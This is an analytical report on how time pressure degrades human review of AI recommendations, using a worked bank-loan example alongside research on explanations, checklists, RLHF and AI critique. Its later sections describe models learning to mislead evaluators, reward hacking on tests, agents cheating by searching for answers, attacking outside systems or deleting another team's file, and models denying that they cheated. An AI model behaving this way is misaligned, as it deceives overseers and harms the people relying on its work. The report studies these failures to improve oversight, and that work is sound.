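The simplest remedy is to cap the reviewer's load at 48 items a shift, apply every criterion to each one, and let the rest wait. That works for a temporary surge. But if 300 items keep arriving each day, the backlog grows by 252 a day, and after a five-day week it would take one reviewer about 26 shifts to clear. The bank then needs either to have seven reviewers or to reduce the number of recommendations.

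A backlog at least makes the shortage visible. Unaffordable loans that slip through a hurried review may not be noticed for a year, while 1,260 unanswered applicants will complain within days. Those complaints will also press the manager to lift the cap. If the system approves anything that has waited too long, applications held back by the cap will be approved without any review.

The evidence for caps is indirect. In the New York clinics, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, but nobody tested the effect of limiting the number.

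Another option is to send people only the risky or irreversible items. MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures, screens applications this way. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes an AI tool that estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff have to decide only the "To Review" applications.

It is often easier to tell whether a step is reversible than whether it is wrong. A bank can always ask for another document, but it may never recover a loan it has paid out. Risk scores are less dependable, especially if they come from the system that made the recommendation. If that system mistakes a forged payslip for a genuine one, it may also rate the loan as safe, and then nobody will read the file.

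### Thin or deep review

The reviewer can either spend 96 seconds on each of the 300 items, which is enough for checks A and B, or review 48 items in full. The better choice depends on how well the bank can predict which items are wrong.

| How she spends the shift | Share of all errors in the items she reviews | Errors stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B on all 300 items | 100% | 7.5 |
| Full review of 48 random items | 16% | 4.8 |
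| Full review of 48 items, weak risk score | 25% | 7.5 |
| Full review of 48 items, good risk score | 50% | 15 |
| Full review of 48 items, perfect risk score | 100% | 30 |

Deep review is the better option once the chosen items contain more than a quarter of the errors. The 48 items are 16% of the queue, so the score only has to be about 1.6 times better than chance at picking out errors.

She could also combine the two. Checking A and B on all 300 items takes 19,500 seconds, and the remaining 9,300 seconds are enough to finish reviewing 17 items. If she picks those 17 at random, she stops about 8.8 errors, more than with either approach alone without a risk score.

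The table counts every error equally. Suppose an error under C, D or E costs *k* times as much as one under A or B, and the score finds every kind of error equally well. Deep review of 48 items then does less damage than thin review if the share of errors among them is above

1 / (1 + 3*k*)

When *k* is 1, this gives the 25% in the table. When *k* is 1.75, it falls to 16%, so random deep review does as well as the thin review. If errors under the hard criteria do three times as much harm, random deep review is clearly better, even though it stops fewer errors.

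Random selection is also harder to exploit. Someone who learns that reviewers apply only A and B can submit forged documents indefinitely. With random deep review, each forgery has a 16% chance of a full check, so someone who submits ten has an 83% chance of getting caught at least once.

A random sample also gives the manager an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The reviewer will find errors in about 10% of the random items, whereas A and B alone put the rate at 2.5%. A sample of the riskiest items makes the system look worse than it is. As a compromise, the reviewer can check the 40 riskiest items each shift and eight random ones from the rest. After 20 shifts, that gives 160 supposedly low-risk files. If none contains an error, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate among such files is below about 2%.

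In either case, 252 items a day go through without anyone looking at them. A bank might accept that, but Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each insurance denial individually, so an insurer there would need more doctors or fewer proposed denials. An army can't justify skipping the check on one target by saying it examined another thoroughly.

### Dividing or automating the checks

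With seven reviewers, the bank can give each of them only part of the list. Two could check A, B and C, two could check D, and three could check E. A reviewer who checks only E can't just look for empty boxes instead, and if they let everything through, that will be visible in their record.

The split doesn't save any time, and it makes the review less flexible because one absence can hold up every file. Some problems show only when someone compares two criteria, such as a stated income that matches the payslips but not the bank statement, and specialists may each assume that someone else will notice. The low-prevalence effect is also a concern. Only 2.5% of files fail E, so its reviewers would rarely see a real error and would probably need seeded errors to stay alert.

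Automating the easiest check, the search for empty boxes, saves the reviewer at most 25 minutes a shift. The main advantage is that her rejections can no longer come from incomplete forms. If she applies no other criterion, her approval rate will rise to 100%, and her manager should notice.

Reviewers may end up checking only the software's result. Some developers already treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. The screen should therefore say "form complete" rather than "passed", and show the other four criteria as still open.

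Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring software supports showing criteria separately. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, reports that the 93 participants in Kupfer's study checked less when the AI gave each candidate one overall score than when it scored education, skills and personality separately. Their decisions weren't measurably worse with the single score, though. Participants checked more when they knew the system could make mistakes, but reminding them of their responsibility had no significant effect.

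### Approving plans and limits

A developer could spend ten minutes answering 50 of an agent's permission prompts, at 12 seconds each, or reviewing one plan. The plan may well get more thought, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

Limits reduce reviewers' work further because software can enforce them. A developer might let an agent edit only one folder. A bank might decide that repayments can't exceed 35% of an applicant's income, have software reject anything above that, and send reviewers only the requests for an exception. The software applies the limit just as well at the end of a shift as at the beginning. But if 35% is too high, every borrower near the limit is at risk, so setting the limit deserves far more time than reviewing a single loan.

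Plans have a different weakness: the agent may not follow them. Mitchell and colleagues say that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. They recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes, so that reviewers can judge related actions together. They also suggest comparing the agent's summary with the log of what it did. Both checks take time, and approving a plan reduces this later review but doesn't replace it.

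### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The bank could make rubber-stamping harder by hiding the AI system's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view of whether the loan is affordable. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think at the moment of decision.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs on 199 people choosing ingredient substitutes for meals. One showed the AI's suggestion only on request, another made people wait for it, and the third asked them to decide first and then let them revise. According to Romeo and Conti, people followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, and did about as well when the AI was right. But they liked and trusted the forcing designs less. People who enjoy mentally demanding tasks benefited most, so the reviewers who most need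 help may benefit least.

Results from medicine are more mixed. In a study by Cabitza and colleagues, 12 radiologists read scans and 44 cardiologists read heart tracings. Seeing the AI's answer first improved their accuracy overall, but it also made them more likely to be swayed by wrong answers. When they judged first, some clung to their own view after the AI disagreed, while others trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

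A reviewer who decides first also needs enough time to make the decision. Criterion D takes 180 seconds to check, so a reviewer with only 96 will have to guess. Since 97.5% of the files in the example pass D, she could write "affordable" every time and almost always be right. The bank could ask her to enter the share of income that repayments would take, which is harder to guess, but she would still need the full 180 seconds.

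The method may also be less effective if a persuasive explanation follows. In a Chinese experiment, medical students all recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but explanations still misled them when the advice was wrong.

### Why explanations often fail

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 students to choose a drug from five options in 15 cases. GPT-4o's recommendations were right in about 73% of cases, and some students also saw its reasoning. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong.

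On balance, the explanations helped by about 3.3 points. With effects of this size, they would help whenever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. But a bank hires a reviewer to catch wrong recommendations, and with explanations she would miss more of them. She would also agree more readily with correct recommendations, but if she approves by default, that helps only when she would otherwise have rejected a sound loan.

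Khanna and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's ability to write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers. Adding probabilities didn't help. Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' scores by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, compared with 3.1 points when it named only one drug. Seeing the probabilities may have made students more cautious until the explanation seemed to resolve the uncertainty.

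Written reasons may have the most influence on the criteria that require judgement. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, 228 people screened 48 real applications to an MIT Solve competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, people who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, particularly when the AI advised rejecting an application. Rationales increased compliance but didn't improve decisions compared with a recommendation alone.

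In an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the rationale raised agreement with the AI by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria, among experts and non-experts alike, but made no difference on objective criteria, which people could check against facts. If loan reviewers react the same way, a fluent paragraph about affordability will have little effect on how they check for empty boxes, but it may replace their own judgement of the loan.

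Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. The 2025 version found that both beat people working alone. The newer version also reports that the rationales led people to reject more applications that an expert panel would have advanced. The panel's verdict is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these rejections may be reasonable disagreements rather than errors.

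Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In the eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. The explanations were appreciated but didn't significantly change how often people accepted the AI's suggestions. Romeo and Conti describe something similar among 92 radiologists, who seem to have concentrated on the areas a heatmap highlighted and neglected the rest of the mammogram.

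Reading an explanation takes time too. At four words a second, a 200-word rationale uses 50 of the reviewer's 96 seconds. After check A she has 41 seconds left, and B takes 60, so she would no longer have time for B, one of the two checks she could otherwise complete.

How often people follow wrong recommendations can depend on the type of explanation they see. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without an explanation, 62.5% when they saw which features had influenced the AI, and 70.9% when they saw a prediction of what would happen. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises research finding that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to the AI's advice, but not necessarily how well they tell good advice from bad.

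An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the check quicker. Suppose a link to the right line in the right document cuts criterion C from 120 seconds to 30. A, B and C then take 95 seconds, just within the 96 available, and the reviewer stops 15 of the 30 errors instead of 7.5. This fits an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues with 731 people solving mazes, which Romeo and Conti cite as evidence that easy explanations can reduce overreliance on AI when tasks are difficult. But the link has to cover all the relevant evidence. If it leads to one bank statement and the second loan is on another, the reviewer may never see that loan.

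Another approach is to leave out the recommendation and show the evidence for each possible answer. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people rating house prices used the evidence more often in this format than when the AI gave them a recommendation or only an explanation. Using the evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer, but reviewers can't apply a hard criterion if they have stopped looking at the evidence.

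### Easy errors and hard errors

Catch rates can differ widely between types of error, even without an explanation on the screen. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people checked figures from company emissions reports. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

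A manager who tested this group only with typos would have concluded that the review worked well. But the result doesn't show a collapse, because participants may have tried to apply the rules and misunderstood them. They were online workers who had received a short tutorial, and each type of error appeared in only a few tables. If the rules were too difficult, training or expert reviewers would help more than extra time.

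The participants who had to type a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bank that loses far more by making a bad loan than by refusing a good one should still make rejection easy. It could also make approval take the same effort, for example by asking for the key figure in both cases, although the study didn't test that.

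The bonus that failed to improve accuracy paid only £0.75 to the best tenth of participants, so it may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. This one result is therefore weak evidence against the argument in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that organisations must explicitly reward oversight, and that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer.

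People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. A manager could put some sceptics on the team, but their extra rejections would add to the workload.

### Why a longer checklist is not enough

After a serious mistake, an organisation may simply add a question to the reviewer's form. Suppose the bank adds a sixth criterion that takes 100 seconds. The thorough reviewer now completes 41 items a shift instead of 48. The reviewer with 96 seconds per item has 31 left after A and B, so she can't apply the new criterion to every file, though she can still tick its box.

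The best-known evidence on checklists comes from surgery. In a 2009 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item safety checklist. Before each operation, for example, staff had to confirm the patient's identity and the site of the incision. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

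Ontario then made the checklist standard in its hospitals. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted it. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, yet deaths within 30 days fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could be due to chance, and with a sample this large, the results make a halving of deaths very unlikely.

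In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not used the checklist properly. He said that ticking a box doesn't prevent a complication unless someone does what the item calls for. Defenders of the checklist also pointed out that three months is a short time to change how a team works. Deaths later fell at South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, relative to those that didn't, but hospitals that volunteer may differ in other ways.

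These replies are plausible, but they imply that a mandatory list can have little effect despite excellent reported compliance. The 2009 study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a separate control group, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in deaths.

Surgical checklists are only loosely comparable to AI review, because a surgical team checks its own work and most items take seconds. But if surgical teams can tick even quick items without acting on them, a reviewer with no time for a ten-minute check is at least as likely to tick it without doing it. Managers should therefore make sure reviewers have time for a criterion before adding it, then test whether they apply it by planting errors for them to catch instead of counting ticks.

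### Whether a few strong gates work better

Mitchell and colleagues think that tools for overseeing AI agents are built around the agent, so the user has to keep up with its work in whatever form the agent presents it. They recommend several changes at once, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also want reviewers to be people who don't benefit from an approval. Some of these measures don't depend on the reviewer being alert, so they should still work when her judgement has worn down.

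They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can prevent fatigue from long sessions. They don't test the package, which also has drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measurements.

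*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers built a system in which AI agents carry out a social science study, from the research question to the draft paper. In the first version, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method and the decision to publish. In the second, the AI wrote its own analysis code and moved between stages without approval. Three experts, who didn't know which version they were grading, found critical failures in 16 of 100 runs of the first version and 72 of 100 runs of the second.

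Part of that gap comes from how the study counts failures. If the person refused to publish a flawed paper, the run counted as a success, so a gatekeeper who refused everything would have had a perfect record. The experts judged the method unsound in 35% of the restricted runs, more than twice the overall failure rate, which suggests that the gates stopped many bad studies. The method was unsound in 69% of the unrestricted runs, so the restricted system still did better by this measure, but the improvement is about half instead of more than three-quarters. Stopping bad work is a success for a review stage, but the study would also need to show how many sound papers the gatekeepers refused.

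A smaller test of 80 runs separated the two changes.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 failed | 7 of 20 failed |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 failed | 14 of 20 failed |

In total, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without, a difference that could be chance. The effect of fixed code is clearer, as 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without. These results support automating the mechanical part of the work at least as much as they support human approval.

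In one case, the system proposed to measure the effect of a Chinese rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. This comparison is valid only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a fixed statistical test showed they weren't. The AI played this down in its early drafts. After several rounds of review, the problem was explicit, and the person at the last gate refused to publish.

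The study compared gates with no gates and didn't measure how the gatekeepers' attention changed, so it doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues. Each study had only three gates, all at points where a decision mattered, whereas a developer may face dozens of routine prompts in a session. The case for gates therefore depends on keeping them few, which may be difficult. According to Zhu and colleagues, a run takes up to 25 minutes and costs at most $1.50. Ten copies running through an eight-hour day would produce about 190 studies for less than $300, and a single gatekeeper would have 50 seconds for each decision.

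## What a model learns when approval rests on one feature

A reviewer who checks only one criterion lets bad recommendations through, but her review doesn't by itself change the system that makes them. If a developer trains the system on her approvals, it learns to produce whatever she approves.

### From approvals to rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

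1. People rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

A bank that buys a finished system may never send its reviewers' decisions back to the developer, in which case those approvals don't train the model. But if the bank tries several versions and keeps the one its reviewers approve most often, it still selects for the one feature they check.

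Suppose the bank trains its system on the collapsed review from the first example, in which the reviewer approves 94 of 100 recommendations and 90 are correct. Each approval earns one point. To save computing time, the developer deducts 0.002 points for every 100 words of analysis.

The system can fill an empty box with a plausible guess of a few words. Doing this on the six incomplete forms raises its average score from 0.94 to almost 1. Analysing affordability takes 500 words, which lowers the score on every file by 0.01 points, and the analysis never raises it because the reviewer doesn't look at it. Training therefore favours guessing and discourages the analysis. The last row assumes that the analysis had been preventing five more bad loans in every hundred.

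| What the system does | Approved | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Looks up the missing entries | 100% | 96% | 4 points |
| Guesses the missing entries | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Guesses, and stops analysing affordability | 100% | 85% | 15 points |

A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell the last three rows apart. The number to watch is the gap between the approval rate and the share of recommendations that are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, breaks this gap into two parts. If *q* is the share that are correct, *c* the catch rate and *m* the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject, then

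gap = (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) − *qm*

Before training, the gap is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Once the system guesses, the reviewer can no longer see the errors she used to catch, so the catch rate falls from 60% to zero and the gap becomes 0.1, although she works exactly as before.

The gap can't exceed 1 − *q*, so it can't be large when the system is very accurate. But a gap of zero doesn't prove the review works, because wrongly rejected items can cancel out wrongly approved ones.

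### The first direct test

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write and run their own tests.

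For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, they used a much narrower reward. A pilot had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of about 34 tests, which is close to training a model on a surviving check.

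| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators caught fell from 70.4% to 52.1%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

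Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on testing.

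Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more correct, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the damage.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the question task. The reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by learning to sound convincing.

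The researchers gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. Even then, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so it may have depended on the older model or how they prompted it.

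Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since hurried judges don't read everything either. If so, the experiment is more relevant to checklist collapse, because a reward model without the passage is in the same position as a reviewer who never opens the file, but it is less relevant to ordinary training. The results show what can happen when approval cannot depend on correctness, but they are poor evidence of how often standard RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real but think the reported effects are inflated.

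### What later studies found

The findings of *Machine Bullshit* (2025) are consistent with the original result. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. In the study's Marketplace test, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a similar commercial case, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

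Zhou replaced the human evaluators with AI judges. A small model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then trained on the ones it had accepted. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of three judges from different model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to approve each one.

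The setting was extreme because Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it was right in 76–88% of cases and the gap was only 9–13 points. On a test of factual questions where the model was 89% accurate, there was no positive gap. In a repeat with another model family, approval rose without better accuracy in three of five runs. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, though even there it is not certain.

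A gap can open without training. Zhou also had a model write 16 programs for each problem and submitted the one its judge rated highest. This widened the gap from 20 points with a single program to 59, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A bank that generates several versions of a recommendation and shows the reviewer the most convincing one could have the same problem.

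### Length, confidence and formatting

Length can affect reviewers' ratings even though few reviewers would list it as a criterion. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering. Reward models can learn such preferences from ratings, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other features they can favor.

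Some preference for longer answers is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough answer with evidence is naturally longer than a vague one. Length is a rough guide to quality until a model learns to pad its answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how easily a rough rule can be mistaken for judgement. AI judges compared pairs of answers about images, and the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. The judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share of misleading pairs to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68% in the first test and 50% in the second.

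The obvious remedy is to penalise length, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can create a different problem. They trained a small model with RLHF and deducted points for each token. With the strongest penalty:

- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as they intended.
- The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

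A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so RLHF doesn't always make a model less truthful.

Other corrections have had mixed results. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), earlier attempts often overcorrected, while its own method reduces length bias on maths questions without lowering the reward model's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had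 enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers also train models on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. Flattery doesn't affect the results, but these checks leave the same gaps in training as in code review.

Researchers can measure how models respond by including a test that honest work can't pass. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses 20 small tasks, such as recognising palindromes, each with five tests, one of which contradicts the instructions. If passing that test requires reporting that "level" is not a palindrome, a program that follows the instructions fails it. A program with a special exception for "level" passes all five tests but is wrong. A person who checks only whether every test passes would reject the correct program and approve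 the wrong one.

This behaviour, known as reward hacking, is common in some tests and rare in others:

| Test | How often models cheated |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut (BaitBench, August 2026) | 57.1% of judgements |
| Hacking tasks, five leading models (AISI, July 2026) | 7.8–14.1% of runs, depending on the model |
| 25 ordinary agent tasks (Gray Swan, December 2026) | 0.8–62.8% of runs, depending on the model |

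The first figure comes from *BAITBENCH* (2026), in which AI judges decided whether each solution used the shortcut. A warning in the instructions lowered the rate by only about six points. The AISI figures come from *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. In those results, cheating included searching the internet for the solution and attacking systems outside the task.

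The third row comes from the reward-hacking test in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security startup Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports one example, in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using. This closely resembles checklist collapse, because a reviewer who checked only the free space would have approved the deletion.

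The three tests define cheating differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. They also create opportunities to cheat, so the rates can't be applied to everyday work. The rates can also be too low. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of cheating in its own review of old test records, but warns that its search tool may have missed others.

It isn't clear whether the problem is shrinking. The best current models rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in cheating over time among earlier coding models, and much more cheating when the instructions were ambiguous. It also raises the possibility that better models cheat no less, but on harder tasks, where people are less able to notice.

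### Why this doesn't require deception

Some of the bank system's early outputs happened to contain guesses, the reviewer approved them, and training made guesses more likely. This process doesn't require the system to have any information about the reviewer or any goal of deceiving her. Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they studied "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. That description leaves open what goal, if any, the model had.

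AISI cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. Training that rewarded reassuring answers could explain even those responses.

Some models reason about how they will be graded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable rewards. They flagged reasoning about pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes, and the model later misbehaved in situations very different from its training. A narrow reward can therefore lead to something closer to deliberate gaming, but it can also produce convincing errors without such gaming.

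The distinction affects which safeguards work. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen's team trained with RLHF. A bank that screens its system for lying could therefore find nothing even as the gap grows.

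### How far better rewards help

Developers can reply that no serious training programme relies on one easy feature. They combine human ratings with tests, expert reviews and several reward models, so a trick that works on one signal should fail on another. The evidence partly supports this. Accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the passage, and Zhou found no inflated approval when answers were rewarded for matching the correct one.

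The type of signal matters more than the number of signals. Zhou's three judges failed together because they all responded to how plausible an answer looked. Telling a single judge to recalculate the answer also helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given. When the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem independently, the gap did not grow. But this only works if the judge can solve the problem and there is one answer to compare. The smallest judge did worse when it had to answer first, because its own answers were mostly wrong.

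More criteria can also help if the model can't predict which ones count. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same list twice. Its own method instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins. The paper acknowledges that models can still learn to meet the criteria as written while the overall quality of their work falls.

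The bank could mix in a small number of full reviews. Skipping the affordability analysis produces five more bad loans per hundred. If a thorough reviewer examines a random 16% of files, as in the earlier example with 48 of 300, skipping the analysis loses the system 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 points per file. Doing the analysis loses it 0.01 points, so the system still scores higher by skipping it. If the bank raises the penalty for a rejection after a full review from one point to two, skipping loses 0.016 points and the analysis becomes worthwhile, without a full review of every file.

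It also has to measure the gap again after each round of training, using the new system's output. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of old answers can't show whether a correction worked or shifted the problem to another feature. In the loan example, a reviewer tested on last year's files would still catch all six incomplete forms, but the new system no longer makes that mistake where she can see it.

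## Using critique, debate and decomposition under time pressure

With 96 seconds per file, the loan reviewer has time for only two of her five checks. Scalable oversight methods could make the other three quicker. Another AI system might point out a forged payslip, argue that the borrower can't afford the loan, or break the affordability question into small sums. Some of these methods have helped people in experiments, but each also gives a hurried reviewer something new and easy to rely on instead of the criterion.

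### AI critique

Critique adds a step between the recommendation and the decision:

1. The AI system makes its recommendation.
2. A critic, which can be a different model or the same one with new instructions, lists possible problems and quotes the passage that each one concerns.
3. The reviewer checks the listed problems, discards the false ones and adds any others she finds.
4. She approves or rejects the recommendation.

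This saves most time on criteria where an error is slow to find but quick to confirm. Finding a second loan in forty pages of bank statements may take minutes, but confirming it takes seconds once the critic has quoted the line. Suppose a critic cuts C, D and E to 10 seconds each. All five checks then take 95 of the 96 seconds. If the critic finds 60% of the errors under those three criteria and the reviewer confirms them all, the overall catch rate is

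25% + 0.6 × 75% = 70%

She stops 21 of the day's 30 errors, compared with 7.5 when she had time only for A and B. But if the critic flags nothing, she has nothing to confirm, and she can't assess affordability from scratch in ten seconds. So the nine errors the critic misses get through every day, even at a load she can manage.

At 1,440 files a day she has 20 seconds for each. She might check the form for empty boxes, look for a flag from the critic, and reject every flagged file. She would still stop half of all errors, but the flag would be her surviving check, and her catch rate for C, D and E would be the same as the critic's. If the critic also flags 10% of good loans, she will reject about 130 of them a day along with 65 bad ones. If she gets tired of false flags and starts dismissing them, she will be checking only criterion A and catching 5% of errors.

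Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of whether a model's critiques help people find flaws, reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Participants looked for faults in summaries, some of which contained a planted flaw. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to find nearly everything.

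Saunders and colleagues found that most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, which is encouraging because omissions are hard for reviewers to notice. But they also found signs that models can detect a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, so the lack of a critique is weak evidence that an answer is sound.

OpenAI's later critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then trained the critic on people's ratings of its comments. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

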